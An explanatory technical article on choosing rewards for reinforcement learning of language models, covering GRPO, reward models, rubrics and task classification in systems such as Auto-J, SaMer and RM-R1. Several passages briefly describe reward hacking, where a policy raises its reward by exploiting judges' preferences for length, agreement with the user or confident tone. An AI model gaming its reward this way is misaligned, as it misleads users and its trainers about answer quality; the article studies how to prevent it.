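# Classifying Tasks and Choosing Evaluation Criteria for Rewards in Language Model Training

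## From a model's answer to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its attempts a number, called the reward, and adjusting the system to earn higher rewards. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, after those models have learned to write by predicting text. The model being trained is called the policy. The reward is easy to define for a chess program, because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. But people ask language models to translate contracts, repair programs and write birthday poems, and good answers to these requests have little in common. Someone has to decide what the reward measures, because training will push the policy towards whatever that is.

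### The training loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, the text of a request, which the training software draws from a large collection. The policy writes several answers to it, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. A reward function gives each answer a number. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

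A common rule for the update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. If the policy writes G answers to a prompt and they earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

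$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. In the basic version every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer shares that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, a negative one less. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: a limit on what a single update can gain by shifting probabilities, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question for DeepSeekMath. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) it sampled 16, with 32 questions to a step.

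Suppose 16 answers to a mathematics problem each receive a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong produce larger advantages. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

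The advantages depend only on how the rewards for answers to the same prompt compare with each other, so adding ten points to every reward in a group, or doubling every reward, leaves them unchanged. A reward function that ranks those answers in the wrong order therefore trains the policy in the wrong direction, even if each score looks reasonable by itself.

### Where the number comes from

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward functions by their source: models that learn from preferences, automatic rules, and language models that act as judges.

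A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the winner a higher score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives in this form (with slightly different letters):

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

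Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the annotator preferred, y_l the other answer, and r the score. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either answer. If one answer scores a point higher, the annotator has a 73% chance of preferring it, and with a two-point difference the chance is 88%. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

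The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. GRPO handles this well because subtracting the group mean removes the offset.

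Losing the annotators' reasons is more serious. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLBFF* that the comment with the most votes is the funniest in some Reddit forums, but tends to be the most correct on the mathematics section of StackExchange. A reward model trained on both learns a mixture of unwritten standards. It can also learn accidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with the user. A policy that exploits these patterns raises its reward without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

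A verifiable reward replaces the learned score with an automatic check. In its simplest form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives for GRPO, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. For programming contests, software ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept their reasoning between designated tags.

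DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for tasks whose answers a program could check, because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs. It did use them for general requests that a program can't check, such as writing a birthday poem, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Program checks can also make mistakes. A strict one may reject "180 minutes" when the stored solution is "3 hours".

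A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. It needs no training of its own, and a developer can change the standard it applies by editing its written instructions. Its verdicts are less consistent than a program's. Yang and colleagues note that judges are biased towards wordy answers and answers in a certain position, and that they have limited reliability on complicated facts.

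In practice, developers mix the three sources. DeepSeek used its own model DeepSeek-V3 as a judge to produce training data for a reward model. The company asked for each verdict four times, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap between the answers. Some reward models are generative, which means they score answers by writing text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the kind that writes a critique gives reasons for its verdict, whereas an ordinary reward model returns a single number with no explanation.

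### Dimensions, criteria and rubrics

Another remedy is to fix the grounds in advance instead of exposing them afterwards. A dimension is a general aspect of quality, such as accuracy or originality. A criterion is a specific statement that a judge can check, such as "the answer identifies the line that causes the crash". A rubric is a set of dimensions or criteria with instructions for scoring them, and often with weights. The word comes from education, where a rubric is a marking guide.

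*The Rules of the Game*, a survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues (May 2026), distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score several items separately. An analytic rubric can show why an answer failed, for example by giving it full marks for style and none for accuracy, whereas a holistic score of 2 out of 5 doesn't show what went wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), adds an atomic level, at which each item is a yes-or-no question. It treats the holistic kind more as a forerunner of rubrics than as a proper rubric. That view has some merit, because a single overall score specifies very little.

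Training needs one number, though, so the separate scores have to come together again. The usual tool is the normalized weighted average:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The rubric has k items, c_j is the answer's score on item j, and w_j is that item's weight. Liu and colleagues score each item from 0 to 1, but any common scale works. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result on that scale, so rewards from a four-item rubric and a twenty-item rubric are comparable. Within a GRPO group this division has no effect, because the same rubric scores all the answers and only the proportions between the weights matter. Other rules can let one failed criterion cancel the whole reward. When there are several rewards, standardizing each one before adding them can give different advantages from adding them first.

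### Four steps and an example

A reward that suits the request takes four steps:

1. Classify the task.
2. Derive the criteria for that kind of task.
3. Score the answer on each criterion.
4. Combine the scores into one reward.

Suppose a user pastes in a program that crashes and asks why. The classifier labels the request as debugging, and a judge uses a rubric to score each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency, politeness and accuracy. Answer A is smooth and friendly but wrong about which line causes the crash, while Answer B is curt and a little clumsy but correct about the bug.

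| Answer | Fluency | Politeness | Accuracy | Reward with equal weights | Reward with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, even though the judge's scores in the table are all fair. The error is entirely in the weights. If fluency and politeness split the remaining weight equally, the correct answer ranks first once accuracy has more than about 38% of the total, compared with the 33% it has under equal weights.

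GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so if A and B were the whole group, the better answer would have an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap between their rewards was 0.33 or 2.7. Equal weights would therefore push the policy towards the friendly wrong answer as hard as the other weights would push it towards the bug fix. In larger groups, the size of the gap does matter, relative to the other gaps.

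The choice of dimensions can also reverse the result. If we drop politeness and weight the other two equally, B wins by 3.5 to 3. A classification error would affect the result even earlier. If the classifier had mistaken the request for small talk, the rubric might have weighted friendliness heavily, and careful scoring would not have fixed the problem.

### From one score to many criteria

Early systems did not classify tasks or choose criteria for each one. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt by overall preference, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt for training a Bradley-Terry reward model. OpenAI's contractors also sorted the prompts into categories and found that 45.6% asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for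 brainstorming and 3.5% asked for classification. OpenAI used these categories only to describe the data, and a single learned reward model scored the answers to every kind of prompt.

The next generation of datasets split that score into a few attributes, the same ones for every prompt. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 rate 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To test the split, the researchers trained one reward model partly on the average of the four ratings and another on a single overall rating from GPT-4. Across four datasets of human preferences, the first model agreed with the human choice 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of that small lead came from one dataset. The two kinds of rating were also collected differently, because GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when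 it rated the separate attributes but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating. So the result is weak evidence that splitting the score helps, and it doesn't show whether these four attributes suit every task.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *HelpSteer* that creativity and humor can improve a story but add nothing to a text classification and may hurt in a formal business setting. They therefore looked for attributes that matter across more kinds of task. Human annotators rated 37,120 samples from 0 to 4 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The first four together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. That is a good fit, but it was calculated across summaries, rewrites, brainstorming and other tasks together, so a formula based on these attributes could still misjudge one kind of task.

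For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues combined the ratings into a training reward, the sum of 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad on a benchmark for reward models. Correctness had the largest weight for every kind of prompt, from questions about tax rules to requests for limericks.

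By 2025 the same group at NVIDIA had stopped using the fixed list. For *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues had a language model read human reviewers' written comments and extract the principles each reviewer had applied, with a yes or no for whether the answer met each one. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases. After strict filtering, 1,414 distinct principles remained. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common themes, but reviewers also used much narrower criteria. One reviewer faulted a coding answer for having no inline comments, a criterion that wouldn't apply to a poem.

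## Classifying the task and selecting its dimensions

A reviewer who faults a coding answer for having no inline comments has already recognized the request as a coding task. With an automatic reward, that classification has to be a separate step. In the simplest design, a classifier assigns the prompt a task type, and a table written in advance lists the dimensions for that type. Each type has its own list because dimensions that suit one task can be of little use for another. For example, the survey by Liu and colleagues suggests correct algorithms and robust error handling for code generation, but awareness of safety and guidance that the patient can act on for medical questions.

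### Scenarios and skills

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, wrote such a table by hand for their judge model, Auto-J. They defined 58 scenarios (their word for task types) in eight groups, from summarization and code to creative writing, and wrote 332 criteria for them, most of them broad enough to count as dimensions. The planning scenario has twelve criteria. Clarity, feasibility, creativity and thoroughness concern the plan's content, and structure and layout concern its format. The other six, such as accuracy and harmlessness, are shared by several scenarios. Some of these have exceptions. Accuracy doesn't apply if the user asks for an opinion, and richness of information doesn't apply if the user wants a short answer.

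To assign scenarios, Li and colleagues trained a classifier from Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They first used ChatGPT to generate about ten requests per scenario, trained a preliminary classifier on these, and used it to label real requests from two collections of chats. They then corrected up to 50 labels per scenario by hand and trained the final version. It chose the right scenario for 72.55% of 623 test requests, which is far better than chance with so many options.

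GPT-4 was given the criteria when it wrote the example comparisons used to train Auto-J, but Auto-J itself never receives them, because early versions that did often just paraphrased them. GPT-4 also kept too closely to the criteria when it judged a single answer, so the researchers had it write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge the two. The critiques written without criteria were shorter but picked up details that the list didn't cover, so even the right list for a scenario can miss what matters in a particular request.

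*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) assigned each prompt several skills instead of a single label. The skills served as dimensions and came from a list of 12 that included logical correctness, factuality, insightfulness and readability. GPT-4 read each prompt and a reference answer and picked the three most important skills, and a judge then scored the response being evaluated from 1 to 5 on each. Human labelers accepted 95.22% of GPT-4's skill choices on a sample of 200 prompts. This figure isn't comparable with Auto-J's 72.55%, since accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than arriving at the same label independently. GPT-4 also had the help of a reference answer, which open-ended training prompts usually lack.

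Scoring by skill brought GPT-4's scores somewhat closer to those of human raters, raising the rank correlation from 0.64 for a single overall score to 0.68 (1 would mean the same ranking). The comparison was a little unfair to the overall score, because Ye and colleagues used it as the answer's score on every skill, so it could never match a human who found an answer factual but hard to read. When they removed the written descriptions of what each score from 1 to 5 means, the correlation for scoring by skill fell to 0.65. Choosing the right skills therefore seems to help little without those descriptions.

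### One label or several, fixed or free

A table with 58 scenarios can hold at most 58 lists of criteria, whereas choosing three skills out of 12 allows 220 combinations without anyone having to write them out. However, each skill then needs a definition that works for every task, so the same readability scale has to apply to a proof and a limerick. With task types, the author of the table can adapt the definition to each type. For example, accuracy can mean correct terms and clauses in a legal document, and agreement with current medical knowledge in medical advice.

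A language model could also name each task in a few words of its own instead of choosing from a list. These labels can describe tasks that nobody foresaw. But a lookup table needs exact matches, so "code debugging" and "bug fixing" would be separate entries. Someone has to merge the synonyms, or a model has to choose suitable dimensions for each new label. Accuracy also becomes harder to measure, because the tester must first decide which labels mean the same thing.

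### How SaMer learned to choose dimensions

*SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used task types to teach a model which dimensions to choose, so that the finished model would not need the types. It defined 36 scenarios and 42 dimensions, and three graduate students decided which dimensions belong to which scenario. For each scenario, they collected ten questionnaires from volunteers and kept as candidates the dimensions that more than 60% had selected. They then consulted earlier work such as Auto-J and settled the list by discussion. A candidate needed at least seven votes, so one volunteer's vote could decide whether a dimension was considered.

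Most of the lists look sensible. The list for mathematics exam problems includes accuracy, step-by-step explanation and stating the result first. The list for creative writing includes originality, emotion and pacing, but leaves out accuracy.

Feng and colleagues next gathered pairs of answers from eight public collections. An 8-billion-parameter classifier, trained partly on Auto-J's labeled requests, assigned each prompt a scenario. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to check these labels and discarded the doubtful ones. GPT-4o then compared the two answers on each of the scenario's dimensions and gave an overall verdict. They kept the 78% of the data in which that verdict matched the human-verified preference. The dataset has 135,402 pairs.

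Three graduate students reviewed 360 pairs to check the dimension verdicts, and their majority vote agreed with GPT-4o 82.49% of the time. They could see GPT-4o's analyses, which probably raised the agreement.

SaMer consists of a language model, which turns text into 4,096 numbers, and three small networks called heads, which take those numbers as input. Training changes only the heads. Each head produces 42 values, one per dimension, and has its own loss, a number that training is meant to lower.

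The selection head predicts which dimensions apply. It reads only the prompt and gives each dimension j a value η_j. If P is the set of dimensions on the scenario's list, its loss is

$$L_{\text{select}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\in P}e^{-\eta_i}\Big)+\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\notin P}e^{\eta_j}\Big)$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the values of the listed dimensions rise above zero, and the right-hand term shrinks as the values of the others fall below zero. If accuracy belongs on the list and has a value of 3, it adds 0.05 to the sum in the left-hand term. At −3 it adds 20, so training pushes its value up.

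The scoring head reads the prompt together with an answer and scores the answer on each dimension. Let s_j^A and s_j^B be the scores of answers A and B on dimension j, and let p_j be 1 if GPT-4o preferred A on that dimension, −1 if it preferred B and 0 for a tie. Then

$$L_{\text{score}}=\sum_{j\in P}\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;\gamma-p_j(s_j^A-s_j^B)\big) & \text{if } p_j\neq 0\\[2pt] |s_j^A-s_j^B| & \text{if } p_j=0\end{cases}$$

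The margin γ is 0.3. Suppose A is the more accurate answer and scores 0.7 for accuracy, while B scores 0.6. A's lead of 0.1 is 0.2 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once A leads by 0.3. For a tie, training pulls the two scores together. Dimensions that aren't on the list don't affect the loss.

The weighting head reads the prompt and produces nonnegative weights w_j that sum to 1. The overall score S of an answer is the average of its 42 dimension scores, weighted by w_j. The loss L_overall has the same form as the scoring loss, with S in place of the dimension scores and the overall preference in place of p_j. Training minimizes the equally weighted sum of the three losses. The weights have no labels of their own, so the model has to infer that creativity matters more in a story than in a contract from which answers won overall and which won on each dimension.

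SaMer needs no scenario label for a new prompt because its selection and weighting heads work directly from the text. On one graphics card, it rated an answer in 0.04 seconds on average, while Prometheus 2, a judge of similar size that writes out its assessment, took 0.64 seconds. At those speeds, rating the 512 answers in one step of DeepSeek-R1's training would take about 20 seconds with SaMer and about five and a half minutes with Prometheus 2.

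### What SaMer chose and how well it judged

Feng and colleagues measured the selection by precision, the share of selected dimensions that are on the scenario's list, and recall, the share of the list that the model selected. SaMer had a precision of 74.84% and a recall of 72.33%. GPT-4o, which chose from the same 42 dimensions, had a precision of 63.42% and a recall of 38.10%. At those rates, SaMer would select about ten of the 14 dimensions on the list for mathematics exams, and GPT-4o would select about five. Each would also select about three dimensions that aren't on the list.

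But the answer key was the lists made by three students in Hangzhou, and SaMer had been trained on those lists while GPT-4o had not. In a fairer test, people judged which model selected better dimensions for 108 prompts from Auto-J's test data, in scenarios that SaMer had not covered. GPT-4o won 48.15% of the time, which is close to even. SaMer had learned its own table well, but there is little evidence that it chooses better dimensions for unfamiliar tasks.

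The learned weights differ by task in mostly plausible ways. For creative writing, creativity had the largest average weight, followed by logic, relevance, harmlessness and style. For mathematics, the main dimensions were accuracy, logic, clarity and step-by-step explanation. For legal documents, logic came first, then harmlessness and clarity. The absence of accuracy from those top three is odd, since a contract can be logical and still contain a wrong clause.

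As a judge of whole answers, SaMer had mixed results against ArmoRM, the reward model from which Feng and colleagues initialized it. (ArmoRM already combines several scores with weights that depend on the prompt.)

| Test | ArmoRM | SaMer |
|---|---|---|
| FLASK ratings, correlation with humans | 0.359 | 0.515 |
| AlpacaEval, accuracy without ties (%) | 76.74 | 81.38 |
| Preference Bench, accuracy (%) | 86.90 | 83.50 |
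| LLMBar, Neighbor subset (%) | 67.16 | 86.57 |
| LLMBar, Natural subset (%) | 93.00 | 84.00 |
| LLMBar, GPTInst subset (%) | 77.17 | 54.35 |

LLMBar tests whether an evaluator can recognize which answer follows the instruction. Its Neighbor and GPTInst subsets contain answers written to look good while departing from the instruction. SaMer did little better than chance on GPTInst. Only 14 of the 36 scenario lists include instruction-following, which may have taught the model to neglect it, but that wouldn't explain the large gain on Neighbor.

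SaMer's better judging on AlpacaEval could come from choosing dimensions for each prompt, from its 135,402 extra training pairs, or from both. Feng and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on the same pairs but using one fixed list of dimensions for every prompt. In their ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, they varied only the weight of each loss.

### From evaluating answers to training on them

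Feng and colleagues tested SaMer as an evaluator and left its use as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work. Two systems from 2026 trained policies with rewards computed by first classifying the task, but neither is based on SaMer's three heads.

*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaptRubric, a reward system for agents that operate phones and computers by tapping and typing. The reward is 1 if a judge decides that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. AdaptRubric sorts each instruction into one of eight families and looks up that family's dimensions. For deletion tasks, the dimensions are scope, target and completeness, because an agent that deletes too much has failed. For sending a message, they are source, recipient, channel and confirmation. A model then adds up to two checks specific to the instruction, such as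 whether new text was put in the right place in a note.

Their ablation is the most direct evidence that a task type's dimensions can make a judge's verdicts more accurate. On 1,409 recorded attempts, a judge given only the instruction and screenshots was right 81.5% of the time. Adding the family's rubric raised this to 84.9%, and adding only the instruction-specific checks raised it to 85.2%. Adding both raised it to 86.9%, so each contributed something the other lacked.

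The effect on training is harder to see. With AdaptRubric as the reward for GRPO, an agent's success rate on the MobileWorld benchmark rose from 19.70% to 23.93%. But DigiRL, an older and simpler judge, raised the same agent's rate to 23.08% with one model call per attempt instead of three. The 0.85-point difference is one task out of the benchmark's 117. Xiong and colleagues had also built their family rubrics partly from attempts at MobileWorld tasks, which may have given AdaptRubric some advantage.

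For ordinary text, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used a small model to give each prompt a coarse task label. The label determines which instructions GPT-5 follows to write a rubric for that prompt, but is not itself used for scoring. The full reward combines the rubric with an overall score and program checks for requirements such as length. Training with this reward raised the average over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points for all four policies. In their controlled comparison, Weng and colleagues left out the rubric, the overall score or the program checks, but kept the label whenever they used a rubric, so the results don't show how much the label helped.

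### Requests that fit no single type

Suppose a user writes, "Summarize this sales report, then write a funny slogan for the team." SaMer's table lists faithfulness but not creativity for summarization, and creativity but not faithfulness for creative writing. A classifier that allows only one label must ignore one of the two tasks. If it picks summarization, training on this prompt will reward dull slogans as long as the summary is good.

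Combining the two lists is better, but it doesn't determine which dimension applies to which part of the answer. A judge that checks the whole answer for faithfulness could mark the slogan down for a joke that isn't in the sales report. FLASK's three skills have the same problem and must also cover both tasks. SaMer's selection head can in principle select dimensions from both lists, but each of its training examples had a single scenario, so none had a combined list as the right answer. AdaptRubric has a separate family for instructions with several goals. The judge applies the relevant family's rubric to each goal and grants success only if the agent achieves all of them. All-or-nothing success suits a phone agent that must copy an address and then send it. It would be too coarse for the summary and slogan, though judging the two parts separately would still be right.

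A request can also fit none of the listed categories. An early version of Auto-J had scenarios for peer review and for refusing requests, but these were later removed. Its catch-all category, "others", was the largest in the classifier's test data, with 79 of the 623 requests. The fallback list of criteria therefore matters, since it may apply to more prompts than any carefully written list. Fallback lists differ greatly in what they cover. AdaptRubric's general family covers the logic of the task, the agent's actions and the final state of the screen, which are relevant to almost anything an agent does. SaMer's list for "Other" includes emotion, style and vividness but not accuracy, so a lively answer to an unusual factual question would be rewarded whether or not it is true.

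In other cases the prompt's type is obvious but suggests the wrong criteria. "Write a poem about the periodic table" is creative writing. If the user wants to amuse a chemist friend, a factual error about helium does no harm, but if the user is revising for an exam, accuracy matters most. A classifier can't recover a purpose that the prompt doesn't reveal. One of Auto-J's general criteria partly addresses this problem by counting an answer as good if it makes a reasonable inference about an unclear intention and asks for more information. The reward can then favor answers that handle the ambiguity well, even if the classifier can't resolve it.

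*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) raises a more general objection, that the relevant dimensions and their weights depend on the two answers being compared as well as the prompt, so nobody can know them from the prompt alone. For example, if two translations are equally faithful, a reader will choose between them on style. People do explain their choices this way, but prompt-based selection can handle this case. If all the answers tie on faithfulness, that dimension adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. Style then decides the order without any change of weights. The objection does hold when an answer has a fault that nobody thought to list. Choosing dimensions separately for each pair would catch it, but a group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, and scores based on different standards are hard to combine into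 one ranking.

### How fine the types should be

Using fewer task types makes classification more reliable but the criteria for each type less specific. The reward model RM-R1 distinguishes only chat from reasoning. A classifier will seldom confuse the two, but "chat" covers both condolences and travel plans, so a list of criteria that suits both has to be general. Auto-J's 58 scenarios allow much more specific lists, but even a careful human might be unsure whether a task belongs in "math reasoning" or "exam question with math."

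Finer task types also have less data each. Auto-J's classifier had six training examples and two test examples for simplifying code, so its accuracy for that scenario is close to unknown. Someone also has to write and check a list of dimensions for every extra type, and mistakes can get through. In SaMer's published table, the lists for data analysis and question generation are identical to the one for chitchat, which includes emojis, emotion and vividness but not accuracy. This may be a copying error in the table alone. If the researchers used the same lists for their data, GPT-4o compared 3,863 pairs of data analyses on their emojis but not on whether the analysis was correct, and even a perfect task classifier would not have prevented this.

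Task labels are useful only if they lead to different dimensions. SaMer's 36 scenarios have 30 different lists of dimensions, although the dimensions' definitions vary by scenario. Ranking, keyword extraction, information extraction and category identification all use accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness and faithfulness, so confusing two of these tasks would leave the list unchanged. A classifier's accuracy therefore overstates the harm of some errors and understates the harm of others. A better measure would weight each error by how much the two lists differ. A developer could also merge task types with nearly identical lists before training the classifier.

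### How a wrong label becomes a wrong reward

A wrong label replaces one set of weights with another. Let Δ_j be the difference between answers A and B on dimension j, with w_j the right weights and w′_j the weights that come with the wrong label. The label reverses the order of the two answers when

$$\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j>0 \quad\text{but}\quad \sum_j w'_j\,\Delta_j<0$$

Leaving out a dimension can harm an update only if the answers in the group differ on it. If they are all accurate, for example, leaving out accuracy does no harm. The risk of leaving out accuracy is greatest when the policy gets a task right about half the time, which is also when comparing answers is most useful for training.

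Suppose a user pastes in a table of figures and asks which shop grew fastest. The policy writes four answers, P, Q, R and S, and only P and Q name the right shop. The correct label is data analysis, which gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and coherence a weight of 0.3. The classifier chooses chitchat instead, which gives vividness a weight of 0.7 and coherence a weight of 0.3. The judge scores every dimension fairly, from 0 to 1.

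| Answer | Accuracy | Coherence | Vividness | Reward, right label | Advantage | Reward, wrong label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| Q | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.46 | −0.63 |
| R | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 | −0.91 | 0.80 | 1.51 |
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | −1.08 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With the wrong label, GRPO makes both correct answers less likely and both wrong answers more likely. The average reward is 0.56 with either label, so a developer who watched only the average would not notice the problem. If the classifier had chosen reading comprehension, whose list in SaMer's table begins with accuracy and clarity, the correct answers would probably still have ranked highest.

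Classification errors don't average out the way a judge's random errors do. If a judge scores one answer in sixteen incorrectly, the other scores still push the policy in the right direction, and the judge may score a similar answer correctly next time. A wrong label affects the whole group, and the classifier is likely to repeat the mistake on similar prompts. Training would then consistently reward the policy for charm when it answers questions about tables.

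The usual protection is to fall back on a general list when the classifier is unsure, as Auto-J, AdaptRubric and Weng and colleagues all do. Whether this pays depends on the stakes. Suppose the right specific list improves the reward by g compared with the general list, and a wrong one worsens it by h. If the classifier has a probability q of being right, the specific list is worth using when

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{h}{g+h}$$

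If a wrong list of criteria does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the classifier's choice is worth using only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Auto-J's classifier, which is 72.55% accurate, would miss that threshold on an average prompt but could exceed it on the many prompts whose type is obvious.

Developers usually collect training prompts beforehand, which allows another safeguard that a live evaluator doesn't have. They can have a second model check the labels, as Feng and colleagues did for their data, and remove the prompts where it disagrees with the original label. But these are often the mixed and unusual requests, and a policy that never trains on them will first encounter them with real users.

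## Sending different tasks to different reward functions

A task label can also determine whether a program, a reward model or a judge scores the answers. A component called the router sends each prompt to its reward function.

### Which kind of reward suits which task

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek chose the reward for each type of question. If a program can check the answer, the program gives the reward. If the question has a known answer that can be worded in many ways, a reward model checks whether the policy's answer matches it. If there is no known answer, as in creative writing, the reward model receives only the question and the policy's answer.

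Matching a known answer leaves the most room for choice, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares several ways to do it. The strictest rule gives 1 if the reference answer appears in the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. A softer rule uses Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Neither rule can match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", but a language model can. The reward can then be the model's yes-or-no judgment or the probability of its first output token, which serves as a measure of confidence between 0 and 1.

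A strict rule's mistakes are usually less dangerous than a lenient judge's. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right, but a strict rule accepts only the four that say "3 hours", like the stored solution, and rejects the twelve that say "180 minutes". GRPO then reinforces only the four, so the policy learns to prefer hours, which is pointless but keeps the answers right. If a lenient judge accepts a wrong answer because it sounds confident, the policy learns to sound confident, and this may earn reward on every prompt that goes to the same judge.

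When a router picks the wrong reward function, an exact-match check mostly wastes the prompt, but a judge can teach the policy the wrong thing. For example, if the router sends a request for a poem to an exact-match check, every poem gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If it sends a math problem to a judge of friendly conversation, the answers get different scores, and the policy may learn to sound friendlier whether or not its answers are correct.

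### A judge that labels the task first

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) have the reward model itself classify the task. RM-R1 is a generative reward model that compares two answers, and it is prompted to begin by labeling the task "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers math, programming and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended and factual conversation, changes of style and safety questions. For a chat task, RM-R1 writes weighted criteria for that prompt, justifies its choice and compares the answers on each criterion. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution, which serves as a reference answer when the data doesn't supply one.

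In one of their examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and Answer B explains seven. RM-R1 labels the task as chat, weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, and prefers B. An earlier version of the judge also labels it as chat but prefers A, using relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria and leaving out accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues present RM-R1's verdict as a success, but RM-R1 marked A down partly for listing vision loss, which sickle-cell disease can cause by damaging the retina. A judge can therefore give accuracy the most weight and still get the facts wrong. The question also fits both labels, since it is a factual conversation that needs medical knowledge.

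RM-R1 was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after OpenAI's o3 had corrected the roughly one quarter that were wrong. It then trained with GRPO on 64,000 comparisons, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the recorded preference and −1 if not. This reward depended only on the verdict, so correct task labels and sensible criteria were not rewarded in themselves.

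To measure what each part contributes, Chen, Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
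| And written criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| And task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| And imitation (the full RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Classification raised the average by 0.7 points, about as much as written criteria did. Most of the benefit was in reasoning, which rose by 2.1 points. Ordinary chat fell by 0.7 points, but that is only two or three of its 358 comparisons. Chen, Li and colleagues call classification indispensable, which is a strong claim for a gain of 0.7 points when reinforcement learning alone added 3.7.

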